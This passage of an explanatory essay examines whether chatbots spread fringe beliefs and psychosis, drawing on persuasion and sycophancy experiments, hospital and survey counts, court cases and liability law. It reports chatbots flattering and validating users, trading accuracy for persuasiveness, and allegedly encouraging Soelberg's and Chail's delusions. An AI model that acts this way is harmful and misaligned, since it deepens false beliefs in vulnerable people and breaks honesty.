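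A short text did much better in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, people discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them, while some instead read a 200-word message written by a chatbot. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than the message, and with GPT-4.5, 3.6 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so a minute of reading had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

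The most likely reason the message worked and the list didn't is that the message supported the exact opinion the researchers then measured. If so, much of a conversation's advantage comes from addressing the specific belief a person holds. A book can address that belief only by luck, but someone who searches for her suspicion may find a page that addresses it nearly as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial attitude or their age and politics, added only 0.4 points on average. So there is little sign that chatbots persuade by exploiting an individual's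 psychology, although a chatbot given no information about its user can still answer her objections as she makes them. The instructions and training that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. But an expert typing to a stranger lacks most of what makes a sister or a cult leader persuasive, such as years of trust and the power to withdraw affection.

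### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that object

In these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes whichever side the user does. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested such chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Some Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, others with one that questioned them, and a third group with unmodified GPT-4o. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs.

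*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the chat about pets, the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and the questioning one made them 2.3 points less extreme. The agreeing chatbot also made people 4.0 points more certain. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, despite its reputation for sycophancy.

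The last experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. A chatbot that agreed and supplied supporting facts left people with more extreme views than one that disagreed and supplied facts. When neither chatbot gave facts, people's views did not differ in extremity. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Nicholls and colleagues likewise found harmful replies that contained no praise. Participants in the experiment considered the agreeing chatbot unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased, so someone looking for a neutral opinion may choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

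*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied quarrels instead of politics. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat. On a seven-point scale, people who got approval felt more "in the right" than those who did not, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and 1.03 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize.

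In one of these experiments, researchers told half of the participants that the reply came from another person. Those participants trusted it more than those who thought an AI had written it, but the approval made both groups feel equally justified. The same words from a friend could therefore make someone feel just as justified. But Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the poster 51% of the time. Those Reddit users were strangers, however, and a close friend who has heard only one side might agree almost as readily as a chatbot.

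### Why the effects cannot be ranked

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, second experiment | 814 Americans unsure about a theory | Belief before and after a chat for or against the theory | +11.9 or −12.9 points out of 100 | About 6 minutes, then an immediate correction |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | 472 and 1,042 Americans who suspected a plot | Chat against the theory or a list of facts | −5.6 and −6.5 points out of 100 | About 7 minutes; mixed results for other theories after one to two months |
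| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 British adults across three experiments | Persuasive chat or a 200-word message | +2.9 and +3.6 points out of 100 | About 9 minutes; 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o chat's effect left after a month |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 people across three experiments | Agreeing chatbot or a chat about pets | +2.7 points for extremity, +4.0 for certainty | One short chat |
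| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 Americans | Approving or disapproving chatbot | +1.03 points out of 7 | One chat of eight turns |

The 11.9 points for arguing for a conspiracy theory are the whole change during a conversation, while the 2.9 points for arguing about politics are only what a conversation added over a written message. The whole effect of the political conversation was about 10 points, so the table doesn't show that arguing for a conspiracy theory is four times as powerful as arguing about politics.

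The choice of comparison matters as much for sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found a 2.7-point gap in extremity between their agreeing chatbot and a chat about pets. The gap between the agreeing chatbot and their questioning one was about 5 points. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral group, so some of their 1.03-point gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel worse about themselves.

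Researchers often use standardized effects such as Cohen's *d* to compare results measured on different scales, but these effects also depend on how widely participants' answers vary. The 11.9-point rise in belief becomes 1.03 when standardized, and the 6.5-point advantage over the list in the Kirk experiment becomes 0.35. The first then looks three times as large as the second, though in points it is less than twice as large. The first study admitted only people who had answered between 25 and 75, so their answers had a typical spread of about 12 points, compared with about 19 in the Kirk experiment. Dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger standardized effect, even when beliefs change by the same number of points.

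The studies also measured different outcomes. A person can become more certain of a view without adopting a more extreme one, and can change their mind without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most.

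### Asking a chatbot instead of a forum

If someone who has just heard about chemtrails asks on a believers' forum whether they are real, nearly everyone will say yes. A chatbot may well tell her that the trails are condensation and answer each of her objections. Talking to a chatbot can also change the minds of people who already believe. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 Turbo cut belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months.

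A chatbot may help people judge claims more accurately even when they also see other people's opinions. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 people rate political claims on a five-point scale and then reconsider. Those who saw the views of three other participants moved 0.10 points towards the truth. Those who saw two participants' views and a message from an AI moved 0.35 points. (One table in the paper swaps these two figures.) However, the researchers had told the AI which claims were true, and seeing the views of three strangers is very different from belonging to a forum that has agreed on a story for years.

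So some people who take a suspicion to a chatbot are probably better off than if they had taken it to fellow believers. How many depends on what chatbots say when nobody has told them to debunk anything. In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbots casual questions about nine conspiracy theories, including leading questions such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The safeguards varied greatly between chatbots and theories. Companies seemed to have taken the most care over racism and national traumas such as September 11. Those models are now old, but the pattern suggests that safeguards may be weakest for theories the companies haven't thought about, such as one a user is making up during the conversation.

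People also have to want the correction. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. A targeted individual who gets a skeptical reply from one chatbot can try another or go back to the forum.

### Minutes with volunteers, weeks with someone falling ill

Most of these experiments used models instructed to persuade or to agree, so they probably overstate a chatbot's usual influence. A user in a delusional spiral has typically given no such instruction, and the chatbot does not start out trying to convince him of a theory.

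Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments probably understate chatbots' influence because the conversations were short. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted about 2,000 times as long as their average chat. That doesn't mean the effect was close to 2,000 times as large, since a person can only become so certain, and the tenth argument for a belief usually adds less than the first. But participants in the experiments lost more than half of the change in their views within a month after the conversations stopped, and someone who returns to the chatbot every morning never goes a month without it.

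*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports a three-week experiment, which is closer to ordinary use. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support at once, but over time it made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The study was about close relationships and did not test fringe beliefs. It still suggests how weeks of agreement could reinforce a belief in a way that minutes cannot, because a user may stop calling his friends, who are the people most likely to tell him that he is wrong.

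None of the experiments set out to recruit people who were becoming psychotic, and results from other volunteers may understate or overstate the risk to them. The correction worked so well in the conspiracy experiments because participants accepted that the first chatbot had lied. A man who already believes that a hidden network is trying to discredit him could think the network was behind the second chatbot's rebuttal. But if his illness had already made him certain, a chatbot that agreed with him might also affect him less than it affected the volunteers.

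## How many people are affected

Researchers have looked in hospital records and surveys for people who fell ill while using a chatbot, because experiments on volunteers cannot show how many there are. These counts mean little without a baseline, since people became psychotic and believed in conspiracies long before ChatGPT.

### New cases of psychosis in an ordinary year

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 estimates of how often adults have a first episode of psychosis. The average was 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 64 (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, about five people would have a first episode each week in a city with a million adults of that age.

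The rate of new psychosis cases varies widely between studies, from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study. Some of the variation is real. In one multi-country study, the rate was 44.2 among people aged 18 to 24 and 5.5 among those aged 60 to 64. But some of it comes from how researchers count. Many studies count people who come to a particular service for the first time, while others search a register covering a whole health system. For psychoses that are not mainly mood disorders, such as schizophrenia, service-based studies averaged 17.4 new cases per 100,000 and register studies averaged 90.9, though the register figure is very uncertain. A hospital that finds twice the average rate of psychosis may therefore just be counting differently.

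The baseline rate of psychosis was also rising in at least one place before chatbots arrived. Researchers in Ontario followed more than 12 million people born there between 1960 and 2009. New cases of psychosis rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20, and the increase began with those born in the 1980s, according to HealthDay. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that the share of people diagnosed by age 20 was 74.1% higher among those born in 1990–1994 than among those born in 1975–1979. Everyone in the younger group had turned 20 by the end of 2014, about eight years before ChatGPT came out, so it could not have caused those diagnoses.

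Nobody knows why the rate rose. Daniel Myran, who led the study, doubts there is a single explanation, but in Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026) he calls drug use "a leading possibility". Whatever the reason, an Ontario clinic that sees more psychotic teenagers now than twenty years ago would probably have seen an increase even without chatbots.

### Conspiracy beliefs before and after social media

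For conspiracy theories, the baseline comes from opinion polls. About 77% of Americans blame social media and the internet for an increase in conspiracy beliefs. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) tested whether there had been an increase by repeating questions from earlier American polls, some from the 1960s, in the same words. Of the 46 claims, seven had gained believers, 17 had lost them, and 22 showed no significant change. The table gives some examples.

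| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was responsible for President Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |
| The government faked the Apollo moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
| Officials are hiding human contact with aliens | 23% (2019) | 33% (2020) |
| "Are you a believer in QAnon?" | 5% (2019) | 6% (2021), not significant |
| AIDS is a systematic destruction of minorities | 16% (1995) | 15% (2021), not significant |
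| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% (2021) |
| Martin Luther King's assassination was part of a larger conspiracy | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) |

Results from Europe were similar. In 2016 and 2018, Uscinski and colleagues polled people in six countries on up to six theories per country, which gave 35 comparisons between the two years. Belief fell in seven and rose in one, Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%. They also tracked Americans' general tendency to see plots behind events, using the same four questions from 2012 to 2021, and found no upward trend.

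Some of the beliefs probably declined because people forgot the events. The largest drop, from 43% to 12%, was in belief that Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign had made a deal with Iran over American hostages, which few people in 2021 had thought about for decades. Comparing two dates also misses any rise and fall between them. And as Uscinski and colleagues acknowledge, later polls would underestimate belief if people who distrust institutions increasingly refuse to answer them.

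People can also agree with a survey statement without much conviction. Researchers invented a theory for a survey that the government was promoting compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make people more obedient. 11% of Americans agreed with it in 2011, and 12% did in 2021, though as far as Uscinski and colleagues know, the theory never spread among the public.

The internet made an enormous amount of conspiratorial material widely available, yet the share of people who accept these theories hardly changed. That is some evidence that online material replaced older sources rather than creating more believers. Someone who would have bought a book about the moon landings in 1985 could watch a video about them in 2015. But the strength of people's beliefs could have changed even if the share didn't, because a poll counts someone who vaguely suspects a cover-up the same as someone who has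 lost his family over it.

The last of these polls took place in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so the polls provide a baseline but don't measure the effect of chatbots. Repeating them today would also miss many of the beliefs people develop with a chatbot, such as chronoarithmics, because pollsters can only ask about theories they have heard of.

### Counts from hospital records

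Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed that more of their patients had delusions about AI, and Bergson and colleagues searched the hospital's records to find out how many. Of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, they classified 28 (0.013%, or about one in 7,700) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026).

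An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains how the researchers identified the 28 patients. They searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the remaining 73. Besides the 28, they found 17 patients whose contact with AI had been neutral, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but whose notes contained no evidence of chatbot use. Counting this last group as harmed by AI would have doubled the total.

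Dividing the 28 cases by all 215,712 patients gives 0.013%, but the share of psychotic patients harmed by a chatbot must be higher. The 215,712 include everyone who came for help with anxiety, depression or anything else, and only patients with psychosis could be among the 28.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with eight (29%) of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because "they are hungry for answers". Their experiences are new and confusing, and a chatbot will explain them at any hour. But the difference may also arise because first-episode patients tend to be young, and young people may use chatbots more, or because doctors may take a more thorough history from someone they have never met. Both groups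 were also small.

The chatbot's most common role, in 64% of the cases, was as an amplifier, which made existing symptoms worse. Most of the 28 patients were in a first episode, but a first-episode patient can already have symptoms because psychosis often develops over weeks or months before anybody treats it. At least seven patients must have been both in a first episode and in the amplifier group. For them, the illness seems to have begun before the chatbot played a part. The raters rarely judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms.

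*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a Danish study, produced a higher figure because it counted more kinds of harm. Psychiatric researchers at Aarhus searched more than ten million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. After reading the notes, they judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the 53,974 patients, or about one in 1,400.

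Only 11 of the 38 had delusions. That is about one patient in 4,900, much closer to the Vanderbilt figure. Six of the 38 had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder, which a chatbot can make worse by helping someone count calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

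Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Aarhus University's *New research* that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", and his data support him. Nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbots, and the notes mention one for only 126 of the 53,974 patients, or 0.2%. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used one for any purpose, more than 95% of those users would be missing from the notes. But doctors are more likely to record that a chatbot told a patient he was a prophet than that it helped him with a cover letter, so the notes probably omit a smaller share of the harm than of the use.

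### Counts from friends, companies and support groups

Hospital records leave out people who never see a psychiatrist. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to reach these people by surveying his blog's readers, without telling them the subject when he invited them. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

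To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people:

4,156 readers × 150 people = 623,400 people

77 cases ÷ 623,400 people ≈ 1 in 8,000

He treated this as a yearly figure, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he also asked how many of the same people had an identical twin or were called Michael. It gave 0.3% for twins, compared with a true figure of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with 1.3%.

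So 150 seems to be a reasonable guess, but the check doesn't test whether readers can recognize psychosis. Readers know whether a friend is called Michael, but they may not know that a friend spent a month believing ChatGPT was an angel. They could also mistake a friend who merely talks about AI too much for someone who is ill.

Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions, and six of those did not seem psychotic at all. He divided the other 60 into four groups:

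| What the reader reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd new ideas but an otherwise mostly normal life | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now apparently psychotic | 6 |

The last group is what most people fear when they hear about AI psychosis. It included six of the 60 people, so Alexander put its yearly rate at a tenth of his other estimate, or 1 in 100,000. He never met those six people, and the friends he relied on may not have known about a family history of schizophrenia, such as an affected grandmother. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that press reports may also leave out a family history of the illness. Alexander offers both numbers only as order-of-magnitude guesses.

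Alexander's loose estimate is close to the Vanderbilt figure of one in 7,700 only by coincidence. The hospital measured the share of its psychiatric patients affected over more than three years, while Alexander estimated the share of the general population affected each year. Psychiatric patients should be at far higher risk than a blog reader's co-workers, so the hospital probably missed many cases, or the readers counted many people who would not have needed a hospital.

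The strict estimate of one case per 100,000 people a year is about 4% of the 26.6 first episodes of psychosis we would expect from Jongsma and colleagues' findings. A clinic that treats 100 new patients a year would see about four such cases, and a doctor who treats ten of those patients might easily see none. This fits what specialists report. Torous never saw the wave of patients he expected. In University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis*, the psychosis specialist Taylor had heard of cases in which a chatbot triggered psychosis but had not treated any.

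OpenAI can observe far more people than any hospital. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that, according to OpenAI's data, more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. That is at least one in 800, given ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in 2025. Severe distress includes much besides psychosis, though, and signs of it in someone's messages are not a diagnosis. The person may also have been ill for years before using ChatGPT. The figure gives some indication of how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress in any of them.

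The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative, also keeps a list of cases. The list can show what these experiences are like, but not how common they are, because it doesn't count the people who used chatbots without being harmed. It will grow when more people are harmed, but also when newspapers mention the group.

### Coincidence among a billion users

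More than a billion people now use AI. Suppose chatbots have no effect on psychosis whatever, and that users fall ill at a rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, close to the pooled average:

1,000,000,000 users × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 250,000 first episodes a year

That is nearly 700 people a day who use AI and, by coincidence, become psychotic for the first time. The total is rough. It would range from 220,000 to 317,000 using the lower and upper limits of the pooled estimate, and would be about 440,000 if every user were between 18 and 24.

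Most of these people would have used a chatbot only for recipes or homework. But if one user in a hundred talks to a chatbot for hours every day, 2,500 of the 250,000 would be heavy users. Many would tell the chatbot about their new fears, as people in a first episode used to type them into a search engine, and some chatbots would agree with them. Their families would later find thousands of disturbing messages in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, even though, by assumption, it had caused none of the illnesses.

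People who already have a psychotic disorder add many more. In the Ontario study, more than 152,000 of the 12 million people, or about 1.3%, had received such a diagnosis. If the rate were the same among chatbot users, a billion users would include about 13 million people with a psychotic disorder, many of whom would relapse in any given year.

A few hundred published cases, or even a few thousand, do not show that chatbots make people psychotic, because coincidence alone could produce far more.

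The calculation is little help in judging any one case, though. Suppose a man has a first episode of psychosis during three weeks of constant conversation with a chatbot. At the average rate, his chance of a first episode in those three weeks was about 1 in 70,000. His case could still be a coincidence, since we are hearing about him because he fell ill, and at that rate more than 14,000 of a billion users would have a first episode in any three weeks. But that total doesn't show that his case was a coincidence. Chatbots could have caused some cases while others were coincidental, and the calculation can't tell us which are which.

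It also doesn't show that the harm is small. If chatbots caused 10,000 extra first episodes a year, the total would rise 4%, from 250,000 to 260,000. Jongsma and colleagues' average is uncertain by almost 20% in either direction, and young people in Ontario had a much larger rise for reasons nobody has established. A 4% rise could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, even though it would mean serious harm to 10,000 people.

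Nobody can do the calculation for eccentric theories. Doctors and statisticians record first episodes of psychosis, but there is no register of people who decide that they have refuted Einstein. Mathematicians have received letters from people with eccentric theories since at least De Morgan's time, but we don't know how many wrote in a typical year. Allan Brooks would not belong in the 250,000, because his therapist did not think he was psychotic.

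### Reasons to doubt the counts

Most errors in hospital records make the problem look smaller than it is. A case can be found only if the doctor asks about chatbots or the patient mentions one, and the doctor then records it in words that a researcher will search for. The Danish search covered only "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", so it would have missed a note about Replika or Gemini that used neither word. Some people also never see a psychiatrist. A woman who is sure that her chatbot is a god and that doctors want to silence it may avoid them, and a man who has come to believe in a new physics may not think he needs help.

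Publicity has the opposite effect. Since the first news stories in 2025, doctors have had a reason to ask about chatbots, and relatives have had a ready explanation for something otherwise hard to understand. Østergaard attributes part of the increase in Danish notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Greater awareness makes later counts more complete, but makes the trend look steeper than it was. A hospital that recorded two cases in 2023 and ten in 2025 might have had ten in both years.

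Vague labels mostly inflate a count, though they can also lower it. The Danish researchers judged potential harm from notes that other people had written for another purpose. Alexander's readers decided for themselves what counted as a sign of AI psychosis, and some reported friends who had merely fallen for a chatbot. The Vanderbilt raters had to judge whether a conversation had made a patient worse without knowing how the patient would have done without it. A worsening illness will usually keep getting worse for a while, whether or not the patient talks to ChatGPT.

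We can't calculate the net effect of these errors. Any estimate I made from the counts would be a poor substitute for a study in which clinics asked every new patient the same questions about chatbots, whether or not the patient's delusions involved AI.

### One belief or a thousand

Comparing chatbots to the older routes has another problem, which better records would not solve. Alexander points out that if social media leads a thousand people to the same strange belief, psychiatrists don't consider them psychotic, because they have a subculture and the exemption for shared beliefs covers them. If chatbots lead a thousand people to a thousand different strange beliefs, each person may count as a patient because no one else shares their belief. Alexander asks whether this is a real difference or "an accounting convention".

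The convention has large effects. In 2021, 6% of Americans told pollsters that they believed in QAnon, which would be about 15 million adults if they all meant it. Hardly any of them would appear in a hospital's records because of that belief. Comparing patients would therefore suggest that chatbots had harmed a few dozen people at Vanderbilt and that QAnon had harmed nobody, although many QAnon followers lost friends and families. Polls have the opposite problem, because they can find millions of people who share a theory but miss people who each have their own.

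One reason to treat the two groups differently is that a belief nobody else shares is more often a sign of illness. But a chatbot can lead a healthy person to such a belief, which makes the belief weaker evidence of illness. Alexander did not classify the 16 people with strange new ideas but otherwise normal lives as psychotic.

They were still among the cases behind Alexander's figure of 1 in 10,000. He notes that nobody created a diagnosis of "social media psychosis" for QAnon, because "conspiracy theory" already seemed to fit. People who each have a private theory reinforced by a chatbot have no such familiar label, so journalists and relatives tend to call them all cases of AI psychosis, including those a psychiatrist would not diagnose with psychosis.

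## When belief leads to harm, and what courts have said

Most people with a fringe belief, and most people with a delusion, never harm anyone because of it. The few who do are the ones who end up in the news and in court, where judges and juries have to decide who was responsible.

### Deaths in closed groups

By November 1978, Jim Jones had moved his followers to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana, where he controlled most of what they heard about the outside world. They had rehearsed dying together. On the last day, Christine Miller argued against the suicides, and the crowd shouted her down. Belief explains only some of the more than 900 deaths, because armed guards surrounded the meeting and about 300 of the dead were children, who had no real choice.

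In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate died together near San Diego, and nobody seems to have forced them. They expected to leave their bodies and board a spacecraft following the comet Hale-Bopp. The rumor of an object behind the comet came from outside the group, partly through late-night radio, but the group had been waiting for such a sign for about twenty years. They wrote on their website that it was irrelevant whether the object existed.

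In March 1995, members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands. Their guru, Shoko Asahara, had taught them to expect an apocalyptic war. But the motive was partly practical, because he also expected a police raid and wanted to disrupt it. Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

Each of these groups had a leader who decided when to act and followers who carried out the plan. A chatbot user has no such organization, so people who acted alone are a closer comparison.

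### Lone believers before chatbots

In December 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch drove from North Carolina to Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington, DC, and fired a rifle inside. He had read and watched claims that leading Democrats were holding children captive there. He hurt nobody, and he surrendered after finding no children. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Unlike most people with a delusion, he accepted what he found, telling the New York Times that "the intel on this wasn't 100 percent." Many thousands of other people saw the same claims without going to the pizzeria.

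Some offenders who followed QAnon, which grew out of that theory, were clearly ill. Anthony Comello killed a New York mafia boss in 2019, apparently believing the man belonged to the plot, and a judge later found him mentally unfit to stand trial. Researchers at START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, examined 31 followers who had committed crimes other than joining the Capitol riot of January 2021. About two-thirds had documented mental health problems, compared with roughly one in five American adults in a given year. The comparison exaggerates the difference because defense lawyers look for such problems in their clients' pasts, and nobody does the same for ordinary followers. "Mental health problems" can also mean anything from depression to schizophrenia.

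A few targeted individuals have killed or wounded people too. In August 2013 Aaron Alexis told police in Rhode Island that strangers were following him and sending vibrations into his body with a microwave machine. The next month he murdered 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. In 2014 Myron May, a lawyer who thought the government was stalking him, wounded three people at Florida State University. Both men had contacted other targeted individuals online. Those contacts may have made them more certain, but their delusions might already have been fully formed when they went looking for help.

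### The Windsor Castle intruder

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika chatbot companion, which encouraged him. Much about the case is established because he pleaded guilty and prosecutors read his messages aloud in court. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure psychiatric hospital.

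The order of events suggests that the chatbot did not give Chail the plan. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he mixed this with fantasies from *Star Wars*. Earlier in 2021 he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, but he joined Replika only that December. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had begun acting on homicidal thoughts before then. The chatbot may still have stopped him from changing his mind, though nobody can tell whether he would have wavered if it had objected.

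### The Soelberg killing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted some of the conversations on social media. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The suit by his mother's estate was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide, according to Fortune (2025).

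ChatGPT's role is still only alleged. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The estate also claims that ChatGPT eventually convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him, and that neither death would have happened without ChatGPT.

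Even the complaints describe a man who was already suspicious. His estate describes a delusional world he "was more than ready to believe", and his mother's estate says ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking. The Wall Street Journal reported a history of heavy drinking and earlier suicide attempts. The conversations he posted show ChatGPT endorsing some of his fears, but he chose what to post, and someone who thinks he is exposing a plot will probably choose the replies that agree with him.

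Alexis came to hold a similar belief without a chatbot, but that doesn't show that Soelberg would have done so without one.

### Delusions about AI in Quebec's courts

Two famous cases can't show whether delusions involving AI are unusually dangerous. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, searched Quebec's legal database and found 29 decisions up to the end of 2025 about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions featured AI or related technology. They did not record whether these people had used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how talking to one affects people.

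Hudon and Pagé divided the judgments by whether AI was central to the delusion. AI is central if a man believes that an AI is directing his actions, but not if he believes that dozens of enemies are after him and that one of them monitors him with AI.

| Recorded in the judgment | AI central (15 cases) | AI not central (14 cases) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence toward others | 12 | 8 | 2.91 (0.63 to 13.45) |
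| Behavior linked directly to beliefs about AI | 9 | 2 | 9.00 (1.48 to 54.6) |
| Lack of insight into the illness | 13 | 8 | 4.89 (0.79 to 30.1) |
| Refusal of treatment | 9 | 4 | 3.75 (0.74 to 18.9) |
| Earlier violence | 8 | 6 | 1.52 (0.33 to 7.05) |

Violence was somewhat more common when AI was central, but there were so few cases that the data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in risk to a large increase. The only statistically significant difference was in how often the behavior was linked to AI. That result is partly circular, because one sign used to classify AI as "central" was that it justified the person's behavior. Hudon and Pagé also give inconsistent totals, counting 17 people who refused treatment in one place and 13 in another.

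The judges' reasoning is more informative than the ratios. When they found someone dangerous, they rarely cited the AI content of the person's delusion as a main reason. They cited persistent symptoms, poor insight, refusal of medication, drug use and earlier violence. They would presumably have done the same if the delusion had been about radio. Some people whose delusions centered on AI had not been violent, and several of them were taking their medication and had stable supervision.

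In these cases, the courts decided what to do with the person who held the belief. In a civil suit, a court may also have to decide whether whoever reinforced the belief should pay for the resulting harm.

### Publishers

American courts have strongly protected publishers, even when a book's errors could be fatal. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people gathered and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and a federal appeals court ruled against them.

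The plaintiffs had relied partly on strict product liability, under which a company must pay for injuries caused by a defective product it sells, however careful it was. The judges held that a book is a product only as a physical object. A publisher could be strictly liable for toxic glue in a book's binding, but not for the book's ideas, which are "pure thought and expression". They also held that a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts. They worried that the threat of lawsuits would otherwise discourage people from sharing ideas.

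In the 1991 case, the judges accepted earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. They said software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product too. A chatbot is software that produces expression, so their reasoning can support either side of the present argument.

People who reinforce a belief face to face have less legal protection than authors and publishers. A therapist has a duty of care that an author does not. In 1994 a California jury awarded $500,000 to Gary Ramona, whose daughter had accused him of abuse after recovering memories in therapy. The publisher of *The Courage to Heal* faced a much lower risk of being held liable to a reader's father.

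### Platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Suppose a member of a gangstalking forum accuses a woman's neighbor of being a "perp", and she attacks him. The neighbor could try to sue that member, but Section 230 would generally protect the forum.

It is less clear whether the protection covers a service that recommends the post. In Gonzalez v. Google, relatives of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide how Section 230 applied, because the claim that Google had aided terrorists looked too weak to succeed anyway.

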